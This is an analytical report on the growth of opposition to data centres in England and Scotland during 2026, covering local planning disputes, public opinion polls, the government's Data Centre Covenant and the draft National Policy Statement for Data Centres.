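The reported reasons for the Brick Lane decision concern design, heritage and public benefits, not the number of objectors. The council officers who opposed the data centre gave the same kinds of reasons. This is normal, because planning decisions are supposed to depend on the substance of objections, not their number.

An earlier plan for shops and offices at the Truman Brewery drew more than 7,000 objections. Three councillors voted on it in 2021 and approved it by two votes to one. Opponents challenged the committee's procedure in court until the Supreme Court rejected their case in March 2025.

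Save Brick Lane went beyond petitioning this time. It was a formal party to the inquiry, so it could present evidence and question the developers' witnesses. It challenged the jobs figures but still lost, because even a lower number of local jobs was a benefit and the inspector could not choose the masterplan instead.

The campaigners at Iver got further by arguing that there had been a legal error than any of the groups did by arguing about how the land should be used, which is not for the courts to decide.

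North Ockendon is the site where objections have the best chance of affecting the decision. If the planners recommend adopting the order, their report must describe the responses and explain how the planners took them into account. The councillors who vote on the order also answer to local voters, unlike the ministers who decided on Brick Lane.

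## How the opposition grew, March to November 2026

In February, opponents of data centres were mostly national campaign groups and residents of a few places in and around London. By November they also included a large campaign in North Devon, the Green Party and CPRE, a countryside charity that works across England. Polls in the spring found more people in favour of a data centre near their home than against one, but in November more were against than in favour.

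### The Xlinks plan in North Devon

In June the energy infrastructure company Xlinks announced plans for a £13 billion "data campus" and battery storage site on farmland near Great Torrington. *£13bn Devon data centre plan delayed amid farmland concerns* (FarmingUK, 2026) reported that the site covers 850 acres of a UNESCO Biosphere Reserve. Xlinks said the campus itself would take up just over a third of the site. *North Devon AI data centre plan sparks farmer concerns* (Case, 2026) reported that farmers objected to losing productive land.

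The computers would draw up to 1.5 GW, three-quarters of the capacity of all the data centres now in the UK. Even if they averaged only a third of their maximum power, as today's sites do, they would use about 4.4 TWh a year, nearly as much as all 242 metered data centres in Great Britain used in 2024. According to The Ecologist's *Campaigners battle 'monstrous megalith' AI centre* (2026), the site is among the country's biggest, though developers often claim that theirs will be the largest.

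More than 200 people met a representative of Xlinks at Great Torrington Town Hall in late June, at a meeting chaired by the MP Geoffrey Cox. When a resident asked everyone who opposed the data centre to stand, almost the whole room did. A social media group against the plan gained more than 5,000 members in its first week. Neither number measures local opinion, because opponents are more likely to attend such a meeting and anyone can join an online group. But few of the groups that protested in February had drawn so many people so quickly.

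Matt Whittaker, vice-chair of the campaign, feared that ministers would "rubber-stamp" the project because data centres are critical national infrastructure, though that status does not itself grant planning permission. He also thought the campaign had less than six weeks before the project entered the planning system. But in July Xlinks, which had not yet submitted its planning applications, postponed its public consultation, saying it wanted more time to talk to residents and to avoid the summer holidays.

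Xlinks said the scheme could create 650 to 1,200 jobs. That is 0.4 to 0.8 jobs per megawatt, about the same as at Blyth and Potters Bar. Xlinks also offered benefits that might include public open space, a fitness centre, an electric bus depot or a business hub.

On 21 September opponents protested at the Caddsdown Business Support Centre in Bideford, a few miles from the site. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026), an article for the American site Inside Climate News, includes a photograph of the protest.

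Residents in Scotland also objected to very large schemes. In August, TechRadar's *World's second-biggest data center proposed in Scotland meets "huge" opposition* described a proposal beside Auchertool, a small town in Fife.

### The Greens and the "blank cheque"

In late August the Green Party called on the government to "put the brakes" on new data centres. The government replied that technology companies should not get a "blank cheque" and that it expected developers to plan for clean power and careful use of water. *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party's call to "put the brakes" on new data centres* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes both statements. The government's reply was firmer than in February, when a spokesperson said only that data centres would increasingly use renewables. But no national rule then required developers to run their servers on clean power, so they could ignore that expectation.

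Rosa Curling, co-executive director of Foxglove, welcomed any action to pause or slow construction, but said the government and councils already had the power to impose conditions. Her minimum conditions for hyperscale sites covered new renewable power and local water supplies, and were much the same as those in the February letter.

Curling also said that a single site could need a gigawatt, enough for millions of homes, and would bring "millions of tonnes of climate pollution". The comparison with homes is fair if the site runs near full capacity. The emissions depend on the power supply. A 1 GW site at full load would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year if it ran on gas, but only 0.4 million on a grid that met the government's 2030 aim.

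In a petition on the campaign website 38 Degrees, Foxglove proposed three rules, on clean power, water and local consent. The consent rule would change the planning system most. Residents can currently comment on an application but cannot veto it, and a council must give planning reasons for refusing one. If residents' consent were required, they could block a data centre even if it met every environmental standard.

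### CPRE's pause

CPRE wants "a pause on unchecked data centre development until the government has a real plan". It explained its reasons in *What are data centres, and why are we asking for a pause* (2026), published on 27 October, and in its petition, *Data centres risk a land crisis like never before*. The petition has five demands:

- Developers should use previously developed land before green fields or valuable farmland.
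- Data centres should have their own planning rules, covering their effects on the landscape, people and nature, and their use of water and energy.
- Better design should reduce the size of the buildings and reuse their heat locally.
- Data centres should not push climate targets out of reach.
- The public should have a say in how much AI and how many data centres the country needs.

CPRE's proposed pause would end once there was a plan, so it is closer to the Scottish moratorium that Action to Protect Rural Scotland wants than to a permanent ban. But CPRE did not say how good the plan would have to be, so ministers could argue that any national policy was enough.

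Its warning about land is exaggerated for the country as a whole. CPRE says the Havering campus would cover 218 hectares, which works out at about 360 hectares per gigawatt. At that rate, the 6 GW that ministers want would take about 2,200 hectares, and even all 73 GW in the grid queue would take about 26,000, or 0.3% of England's roughly 9 million hectares of farmland. The pressure on land is much greater in the Green Belt west and north of London, where developers want to build close together.

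CPRE also says that even a medium-sized data centre can use hundreds of millions of litres of water a year. That is possible, but well above what most British sites would need. An average 12 MW site running at a third of its capacity would use about 50 million litres a year if it relied entirely on evaporative cooling. CPRE is right that no public body tracks data centres' water use.

CPRE's rule would favour putting data centres on previously developed land, which would protect fields but could move the conflict into towns. The Brick Lane data centre will replace a derelict cold store, and residents opposed it because they wanted homes there.

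### Campaigners across Europe

The campaign also included protests across Europe, which TechRadar reported on 6 November in *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026). The slogan quoted in the headline was the title of Global Action Plan's petition.

British and European groups were already working together before February. In October 2025 the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published a five-country poll with six partners, including Global Action Plan and the Green Web Foundation. In the summary, *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025), Beyond Fossil Fuels asked governments to approve only data centres that run on new renewable energy. It also asked for a ban on gas plants at data centres, caps on data centres' electricity demand where the grid is under strain, and priority for households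 and public services. Developers could still build under these rules, but few British sites could easily meet them.

### What people want from data centres

The February organisers cited that poll as evidence of public support. Savanta, a polling company, had asked 1,001 people in the UK how far they agreed or disagreed with statements about new data centres, in an online survey between 11 and 30 September 2025. Of these, 78% agreed that new data centres should be built only if they run on renewable energy, 73% were worried about the effect on local ecosystems, and 70% were worried about their own water supply.

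The 78% figure is probably a little high, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys, especially on subjects they know little about. But the industry's own polling gave a similar result. YouGov surveyed 2,070 UK adults on 15 and 16 May 2025 (YouGov, 2025) for Alpaca Communications, a public relations agency for clean energy companies, with backing from the trade association techUK. In the survey, 75% supported data centres that run on renewable energy, 40% supported nuclear-powered ones and 20% supported ones that run on fossil fuels (Peck, *Renewables key to public support for DCs, says report*). Alpaca's report, *Powering the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), described public support as real but "conditional".

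People who agree that data centres should use renewables therefore do not necessarily oppose data centres. They also may not share the campaigners' demand that the renewables be new. Across all five countries in the Savanta poll, 72% backed that stricter requirement.

A year later, the campaign coalition People vs Big Tech paid YouGov to ask about conditions again, in the UK and six EU countries. YouGov surveyed 2,366 UK adults on 11 and 12 November 2026. *Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026) gave most results only as ranges across the seven countries. In every country, at least 74% wanted local communities to vote on whether a data centre is built, and at least 69% wanted strict environmental limits. The public therefore seems to support Foxglove's idea of local consent, though people may like it less if a vote stops something they want.

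### A data centre nearby

Five polls in 2026 asked people about a data centre in their own area. Two came from communications firms with a commercial interest in the answer. Cavendish Consulting commissioned YouGov to survey 2,124 adults, according to Peck in *'Gen Z don't want data centres in their backyard'*. *Gen Z most wary of local data centres despite UK support* (DataCentreNews UK, 2026) reported the results a week after the February protests. SEC Newgate, which works for data centre developers, published its survey in *Does Not Compute* (2026).

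The polling company Focaldata named no outside client for *Data Centres Have a Black Box Problem* (2026). *The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026) described a November poll from a Labour-aligned group. *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) reported another November poll, which Ipsos ran with BBC Woman's Hour.

| Poll | Sample and timing | What people were judging | Result |
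|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Cavendish | 2,124 UK adults, published by 6 March | A new data centre in their area | 56% support |
| SEC Newgate | 1,507 UK adults, 11–18 March | More data centres locally "because they are essential to the UK's future growth" | 60% acceptable, 40% not |
| Focaldata | 1,000 UK adults, published 20 April | A data centre within five miles of home | 36% support, 19% oppose, 45% neutral |
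| ThinkLabour | Published 24 November | A data centre "being built in your local area" | 20% support, 39% oppose, 33% neutral |
| Ipsos | 18–23 November | A new data centre in their local area | 16% support, 53% oppose |

SEC Newgate's 60% is the least informative figure, because respondents had to choose between two statements that both included the claim that data centres are essential for growth, with no neutral option. When Focaldata offered a neutral option a month later, 45% chose it.

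The best comparison is between Focaldata and ThinkLabour, because both let people say they were neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 17 points in Focaldata's April poll, and opponents outnumbered supporters by 19 points in ThinkLabour's November poll. The questions differed, because ThinkLabour first explained that data centres are "large buildings full of computers" that run websites, streaming and AI, and mentioning AI may have put some people off. But that seems unlikely to account for a 36-point change, and Ipsos found even more opposition. Opinion has probably moved against local data centres since the spring, though nobody can say by how much until a pollster repeats the same question.

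ThinkLabour, which paid for the November research, had no reason to exaggerate the opposition, because it wants Labour to embrace technology for economic growth.

People who oppose a site may object to more than its location. Peeroo and Wolf of the University of Hertfordshire studied attitudes in Potters Bar. Their paper, *Responsible Data Centre Siting* (2026), begins its discussion of reasons for opposition with doubt about whether the data centre is needed.

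### Support for a halt

No poll clearly shows public support for the moratorium that some of the February campaigners wanted. The closest result is from the YouGov survey for People vs Big Tech, in which 64% of UK respondents opposed government plans to prioritise tripling the number of data centres, though respondents could oppose tripling and still want some new ones.

The description of the plan was also misleading, if YouGov worded the question as Palstra summarised it. Ministers forecast a need for three times as much capacity, not three times as many data centres. Forty new 100 MW sites would triple today's 2 GW of capacity but increase the number of data centres by only about an eighth.

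In March, SEC Newgate asked people to choose between limiting data centres because of their energy demand and building more despite it. Opinion was split almost evenly, with neither side above 55%. People were just as divided on whether net zero should come before more data centres.

### People in favour

In November, a fifth of ThinkLabour's respondents still supported a local data centre. Support was highest among Labour voters, at 27%, while 56% of Green voters were opposed. In the Cavendish poll, 58% of supporters gave local jobs as their reason, although data centres provide few of them. Oscar Beale of Cavendish asked in *What people really think about data centres* whether that left support on "shaky foundations".

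Other benefits might persuade more people. ThinkLabour found that local jobs (35%) and lower bills (33%) were each about four times as popular as money for schools or parks. Another 26% said nothing on the list would make them more supportive. In Focaldata's poll, the most popular benefit was a cash payment to local households, followed by lower energy bills. On this evidence, Xlinks's fitness centre and bus depot will win over few people in North Devon.

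Of the national arguments for data centres that Focaldata tested, people were most persuaded by British control of data and the security of NHS records, and least by competing in AI. But DSIT found that existing sites already meet the demand for computing that has to stay in Britain, so the most popular of these arguments does little to justify the large AI campuses that people are protesting against.

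Supporters in the industry often say that opposition comes from ignorance, and a March poll by SEC Newgate gives this limited support. In the poll, 89% of people said they knew little or nothing about data centres. The share with a positive view was 35% before people read a short explanation and 61% afterwards, but only the second figure includes people who had never heard of data centres. The explanation covered the NHS, banking and the need for constant power, but not carbon emissions or water shortages. People who learn about data centres from a row over a local site will hear a different account.

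### How much February mattered

The February protests did not turn the public against data centres straight away. When SEC Newgate surveyed the public two weeks later, most people still knew almost nothing about the subject, and Focaldata found little opposition in April. Some of the reluctance predated the protests. Between 19 January and 11 February, SEC Newgate asked 532 councillors on planning committees which of eleven uses they would accept on land set aside for non-office employment. Data centres came last, at 45%, and only 22% of the councillors were familiar with data centre applications.

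The plan for a 1.5 GW campus in North Devon was enough by itself to start a campaign there. The February organisers probably had more influence on national groups. They had already published detailed demands and won concessions at Iver, and later campaigners called for similar rules on clean power and water. But CPRE and the Greens could have reached their positions without the organisers' influence, since developers were proposing larger sites all year.

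News from the United States may have affected opinion more by November. In that month's midterm elections, ten states held 41 ballots on data centres. Voters backed restrictions or rejected proposals to help data centres in all but one, according to *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK* (Buller, 2026). The Sovereign AI Leadership taskforce, to which Nvidia and Microsoft contributed, had been watching the American backlash and thought Britain had roughly 12 months to win public consent before it faced the same.

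## The Data Centre Covenant and new planning rules, October to December 2026

The government published two policies in response to the growing opposition on 28 October 2026, the day of chancellor John Healey's autumn Budget. The Data Centre Covenant offers some developers quicker grid connections if they meet five tests. The draft National Policy Statement (NPS) for Data Centres sets out how ministers should decide applications for very large sites in England. By then ministers had also told English councils to give more weight to the national need for data centres.

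The government called the Covenant "a clear offer", according to Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*. It would help deliver data centres faster, and developers would build responsibly and bring lasting benefits to the places that host them.

### The five tests

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) bases its case for more data centres on an estimate that Britain needs 6 GW of "AI data centre capacity" by 2030, the figure in DSIT's 2025 roadmap.

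HM Treasury describes most of the Covenant's five tests in some detail. Bot Mutiny's blog post *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), which is based on the Covenant's text, summarises all five.

| Test | What the government wants from data centres generally | What it wants from "strategic" ones as well |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cover the energy costs they create, make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, support clean power | No separate requirement |
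| Local communities | Meet existing planning obligations, such as section 106 agreements | Agree a Local Benefit Plan with "substantial investment" |
| Environment | New sites designed for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better, low use of public water, reuse of heat where someone nearby can take it | Report each year on energy, water, emissions and heat reuse |
| Jobs and suppliers | Create local jobs, pay for apprenticeships, favour UK suppliers | The most important sites should help develop and use British AI hardware |
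| Security | Provide reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, join government exercises | No separate requirement |

The government "encouraged" all data centres to meet the tests, but only strategic ones seeking extra help "must" meet them. A developer who doesn't want the help can ignore the Covenant, apply for planning permission and wait for a grid connection as usual.

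The first test would matter a lot to households if the government could enforce it. In the earlier example, data centres that needed new power lines added £4 a year to a typical household's share of the network cost. If they had paid for the lines themselves, the household would have saved £8. But the Covenant has no formula for calculating which costs a data centre creates. The electricity discounts in AI Growth Zones are also hard to reconcile with a promise that data centres will pay their full share.

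Local Benefit Plans could pay for parks, transport and town centres more freely than section 106 agreements can, but by law those payments should not affect whether a council approves a data centre. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that a council in Gloucestershire should not have counted a wind turbine developer's promised payments to a community fund in favour of the developer's application. A council that approved a data centre because the developer had offered to renovate the high street would risk losing in court for the same reason.

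The Covenant gives no amounts for these plans, except that they should reflect the size of the development.

### What a PUE of 1.3 means

At a PUE of 1.3, a site uses 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers do, so a site whose computers draw 100 MW uses 130 MW in total. Most of the other 30 MW goes on cooling, and some is lost in the electrical equipment.

At the industry's usual 1.5 to 1.6, the same computers would need 150 to 160 MW. Going from 1.5 to 1.3 would save 20 MW, enough electricity for about 65,000 typical homes. The standard is not demanding for the biggest cloud companies. Amazon Web Services already averages 1.15 worldwide, which would be 115 MW in this example. Operators with older buildings would struggle to meet the standard, but it covers only new ones.

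It is also a design standard. A half-empty data centre usually has a worse PUE than its designers promised, because some cooling and electrical equipment uses nearly as much power for a few servers as for many. Sites take years to fill, so the actual PUE could stay above 1.3 for a long time.

PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It doesn't depend on how many computers there are or where the power comes from. The 130 MW site would use 1.14 TWh a year at full load. Generating that electricity would emit about 0.46 million tonnes of CO2 if it all came from gas plants and about 0.06 million tonnes on a grid that met the government's 2030 aim, but the site's PUE would be 1.3 in both cases.

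The water standard sets no numerical limit, and the "closed loop water systems" that the Covenant recommends can still evaporate water outside. The two standards are compatible, because a PUE of 1.3 allows for the extra electricity that waterless cooling needs.

Annual reports may be the most useful part of the environmental test, since operators do not currently have to publish their water use. The test does not make it quite clear who should report. According to its summary, data centres in general should publish their energy and water consumption, but according to the detailed text, only strategic sites should, and the government will "strongly encourage" existing operators to do the same. A yearly total would also not show how much water a site uses on the hottest days, which is what worries water companies most.

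### What strategic sites would get

A new Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the minister for AI, would help sites with "sufficient strategic value". Bot Mutiny lists four kinds of help. The government would reserve grid connections for these sites, including capacity that other projects give up. It would work with NESO and the network companies to find places with spare capacity before 2030, and help developers take over other data centres' contracts to connect before then. In exceptional cases, it would let developers generate their own power while they wait for a connection.

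Developers wait so long for grid connections that getting one before 2030 is very valuable, which gives the government bargaining power over strategic sites. It has little bargaining power over other sites, and reserving capacity for some projects may make others wait longer.

If speculators in the queue can charge for transferring their connection contracts, the Covenant would reward the behaviour that Ofgem's proposed fee is meant to discourage, even though the government says it supports the fee.

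Nobody outside government can yet tell which sites will benefit, because the Covenant does not define "strategic". The government promised a definition and further criteria "in due course".

Enforcement is a bigger gap. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for a developer who passes the tests on paper, gets the connection and then fails to deliver. The government can withhold help beforehand, but cutting off a working data centre that serves hospitals and banks would be very hard. The same weakness was central to the Iver case, where a contract solved the problem. The government could make strategic developers sign a contract before it reserves their grid capacity, but it has not said that it will.

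### Gas while they wait

Only "exceptionally strategic" projects would qualify for what the government calls a "tightly controlled framework" for temporary on-site generation, and only if the other kinds of help could not get them connected in time. They would also have to meet conditions, including some on energy security. Clark gives gas turbines as an example of what they could use.

A government spokesperson told Alexander that ministers "firmly expect" data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". But the Covenant's tests do not ban gas, and a developer with planning permission and the necessary permits can burn it without the Control Centre's help. Developers are already considering on-site turbines for projects near Slough and Cardiff, and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire, according to BBC reporting that Alexander cites. The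 framework may therefore restrict ministers' help for gas-powered projects more than it restricts how much gas data centres burn.

Gas networks can also reach capacity. Ireland's energy regulator has proposed cheaper gas connections for data centres that agree to be cut off at busy times. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament's AI committee, told Alexander that data centres would most likely switch to diesel, which is dirtier, when their gas is cut off. Britain's condition on energy security could create the same incentive if it works similarly.

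### "Completely lacking in teeth"

Kat Jones, director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would throw Britain's climate commitments "under the bus". She thought the UK was eagerly welcoming data centres while other countries cracked down on them. Denmark, for example, is moving data centres to the back of the queue for grid connections.

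She is right about most data centres, which have nothing to lose by ignoring the tests. The offer of an early connection gives strategic sites a reason to comply, at least until they are connected. The climate complaint is well founded, because a developer can meet every numerical standard in the Covenant without cutting its emissions.

Langford (2026) argued in *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* that the policy will deliver value only if energy suppliers, developers and operators plan for growth together. Langford works for SmartestEnergy, an energy supplier with an interest in being included in that planning. The point is still fair, because a promise to support clean power does little unless someone orders the turbines to generate it.

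The Covenant also doesn't address the industry's other main complaint, the price of electricity. If Dawn Childs is right that this is what puts her customers off Britain, an earlier connection won't change their minds, and making them cover more of the network's costs would put them off further.

### The draft National Policy Statement

Unlike the Covenant, which is about help with building data centres, the draft NPS is about permission to build them. It would apply to data centres in England that use the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects (NSIPs), in which the Planning Inspectorate examines an application and a Secretary of State decides it.

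The draft sets a threshold of 100 MW of "rated IT load", the power that the computers are designed to draw. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, developers of projects above the threshold "opt in" to the national regime by asking, and the Secretary of State has to agree that the project is of national significance. The consultation page, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), likewise refers to projects "requesting" entry. A developer with a 500 MW scheme and a supportive council can still apply to the council. EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026) makes entry sound automatic, describing projects above the threshold as entering the national regime.

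The threshold is unrelated to whether a site is "strategic" under the Covenant. The government may still decide that some 100 MW sites are not strategic, or that some smaller ones are.

The threshold counts only the computers' power, so at a PUE of 1.3 a site needs a total capacity of 130 MW to reach it. Developers often give a single figure in megawatts without saying whether it includes cooling. In the table, such figures are assumed to include it, except at Great Torrington, where the 1,500 MW is for the computers alone.

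| Site | Stated capacity | Computer load at a PUE of 1.3 | Reaches 100 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick Lane | 3 MW | 2 MW | No |
| Woodlands Park, Iver | 90 MW | 69 MW | No |
| Woodlands Park, the scheme refused in 2023 | 147 MW | 113 MW | Yes |
| Potters Bar | 250 MW | 192 MW | Yes |
| North Ockendon | 600 MW | 462 MW | Yes |
| Great Torrington | 1,500 MW | 1,500 MW | Yes |

The answers would be the same if every figure were for the computers alone.

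Ministers have already approved the two smaller schemes on appeal, so they can still decide schemes that fall below the threshold. The developer at Potters Bar has outline permission from the council and no obvious reason to start again.

The threshold could matter most at North Ockendon. Havering's new Reform UK councillors can drop the order that would grant the campus permission, and Digital Reef could not appeal. But the company could ask to enter the national regime, and if the Secretary of State agreed, the councillors would no longer make the decision. Xlinks, which had not submitted its planning applications by July, could make the same request for its campus in North Devon.

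Few operating data centres come near 100 MW, but about two-thirds of the data centre projects in the grid queue have asked for at least that much. Some of these are in Scotland or Wales, and those only slightly above 100 MW would fall below it once cooling is excluded. Even so, developers could probably send most of the data centre capacity they want to build in England to a minister for a decision if they asked, though DSIT expected few to ask.

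### Why the wording matters

An NPS has more legal force than most planning policy. Once ministers have adopted one, the Planning Act 2008 requires them to follow it when they decide an application, unless an exception applies, such as the project doing more harm than good. The inspectors who examine the application can also disregard objections to the policy itself. A resident could still argue that a campus would be too noisy or use too much water, but an argument that Britain does not need so many data centres might fail if the NPS had already settled that question.

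That argument is therefore best made now, while the National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee, a group of MPs from seven select committees, is asking for evidence on whether the draft makes a "clear and evidence-based case" for nationally significant data centres. The ministers' 6 GW figure comes from preliminary modelling and is at the top of NESO's range for 2030.

The MPs also want to know whether the draft protects Green Belt land appropriately. Woodlands Park, Potters Bar and North Ockendon are all in the Green Belt, so the answer will affect the kind of site that has caused most of the disputes around London.

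The combined emissions of several sites are hard to assess. The gas-powered campus proposed at Stewartby would use about 2.3% of the average yearly emissions allowed under the Seventh Carbon Budget, and ten similar campuses would use about 23%. The committee has asked whether the draft deals properly with the combined effects of several data centres on the environment and energy infrastructure, and with their combined waste heat.

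The same problem arises with water. The trade association Water UK said in July that national forecasts did not fully account for data centres' demand, EconoTimes reports. If so, a developer can show that an area has enough water for its site without anyone knowing whether there is enough for the next one. The MPs have asked whether the draft gives decision-makers enough guidance on competition for water and energy.

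Since 2 November 2026, Defra, the environment department, has required biodiversity net gain for NSIPs. Developers must leave wildlife habitats in a measurably better state than before, on the site or elsewhere. Defra's *NSIPs* sets out how data centres should calculate and report the gain. The requirement is stricter than anything in the Covenant, because a developer cannot opt out of it by forgoing help with the grid. But creating habitat elsewhere may not satisfy people at Stewartby, who object to losing a particular wildlife site.

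### "Substantial weight" for smaller sites

Councils will still decide most applications below the threshold. The National Planning Policy Framework now requires them to give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres when they write their local plans and when they decide applications, Clark reports.

Planners use words such as "limited", "moderate" and "substantial" to say how much each benefit or harm should count. Under the December 2024 framework, harm to the Green Belt also carried substantial weight. The benefits of an "inappropriate" scheme must clearly outweigh the harm, not merely match it. On grey belt land, however, a council that followed Pennycook's reasoning at Iver would now have to count the need for data centres heavily in the scheme's favour and give no weight to the loss of openness.

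The rule would probably not have changed the decision at Iver, where the council had already agreed that the need was "overwhelming". It might have changed the advice on Brick Lane, where planning officers saw only "modest public benefits" in the data centre. A 3 MW building would supply only 0.05% of the 6 GW ministers want, so a council could accept that the national need is substantial and still say that the building does little to meet it. Developers will argue the opposite, and inspectors will have to decide on appeal.

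Councils can still refuse a data centre, but they are now much more likely to lose an appeal if they refuse because they doubt the country needs it.

### The February requests

The campaigners who wrote to the Technology Secretary in February wanted this NPS to impose strict environmental conditions. Foxglove and the five other organisations had expected to respond to the draft in detail, and were already concerned about the technology industry's close contact with the government.

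| Request in February | The Covenant | Planning rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the combined effect of data centres on carbon budgets and local water | The tests apply to each site separately | MPs are examining whether the draft NPS deals with combined effects adequately |
| Require a full environmental impact assessment (EIA) for every data centre, covering the computers' electricity and the supply chain | Annual reports from strategic sites, including emissions | Officials still decide project by project whether an EIA is necessary |
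| Make developers prove they will not add to emissions or water shortages, using new local renewables at all times | General support for clean power and low water use, with temporary on-site generation in exceptional cases | MPs are examining whether the draft NPS has sufficient safeguards on emissions and water |

The Covenant does not meet any of the three requests. The annual reports come closest, but they show what a data centre emits only after it has opened, when the government can do no more than learn from them. By contrast, the findings of an environmental impact assessment can lead to a refusal or stricter conditions.

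The planning rules are harder to judge while the National Policy Statement is a draft. Even the final version could not make environmental impact assessments universal, because the statement applies only to nationally significant infrastructure projects. Very large projects nearly always have an assessment, so a developer who chooses the national route will probably produce one. Projects like the 90 MW Iver data centre could still avoid it.

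An NPS could give the campaigners much of what they wanted on combined effects. Ministers would see the largest applications together and could keep a running total of emissions, which no council can do. But the total would omit emissions from data centres whose developers chose to apply to councils.

### Scotland

The NPS applies to England, although decision-makers in Scotland and Wales may take it into account. The Covenant covers the whole UK. Developers in Scotland could therefore get help with the grid from ministers in London while Scottish councils and ministers decide on planning permission. A gas plant of more than 50 MW would need the Scottish ministers' consent as well.

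Developers have planned or announced at least 6 GW of data centres in Scotland, according to Alexander. Fintan Slye, who runs NESO, told an industry conference in May that anyone who wanted to put a big data centre in Scotland should come and talk to him. NESO then said that up to 20% of future data centre demand could go there, which would ease the bottlenecks that leave Scottish wind power unused.

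The 20% refers to NESO's long-term scenarios for Great Britain. It comes to at most 1.2 GW by 2030 and 3 GW by 2050, and the 2050 figure is half the 6 GW developers are already proposing. A NESO source told Alexander that the figure was not "a forecast, target or allocation for Scotland", and NESO has not published a Scottish forecast. The argument that data centres help the Scottish grid therefore supports some of them, but offers little support for all 6 GW.

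In September, Callum MacIver advised a Scottish Parliament committee that data centre locations should be chosen carefully. This applies within Scotland too, because a site on the wrong side of a grid bottleneck would not use the spare wind power.

### MPs examine the draft

The Commons committee on the NPS issued its call for evidence on 4 December and gave people 17 days to respond, until 21 December. It attributed this deadline to the "short timetable" for considering the policy. The government's own consultation runs until 8 January 2027, 72 days after the draft's publication, although the government did not add the consultation questions until 3 November.

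Toby Perkins, who chairs the committee, said data centres would be crucial to the growth of AI but would "come with difficult choices". The committee's questions include whether 100 MW is the right threshold and whether the government has consulted people effectively.

On 2 December MPs debated data centres and food security, and some raised a proposed campus at Longmarsh in Norfolk. MPs from across the Commons warned that the rush to build must not lead to the loss of productive farmland (Case, 2026, *MPs warn data centre boom must not swallow farmland*).

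Two days later, on the day the committee asked for evidence, the government published a direction bringing the Norfolk campus into the national regime. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026) names the applicant as EPL Norfolk Ltd. As at Wapseys Wood and Stewartby, the direction settles who will decide on the project but does not grant permission. But ministers are admitting projects to the regime before they have finished writing the policy for judging them. If they decide any of these applications before they adopt the NPS, they will have more freedom to choose which factors to consider.

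After its hearings, the committee will recommend changes to the draft. The government has to respond to them but does not have to accept them. It must then lay the final version before Parliament, and the Commons will have 21 sitting days to vote it down.
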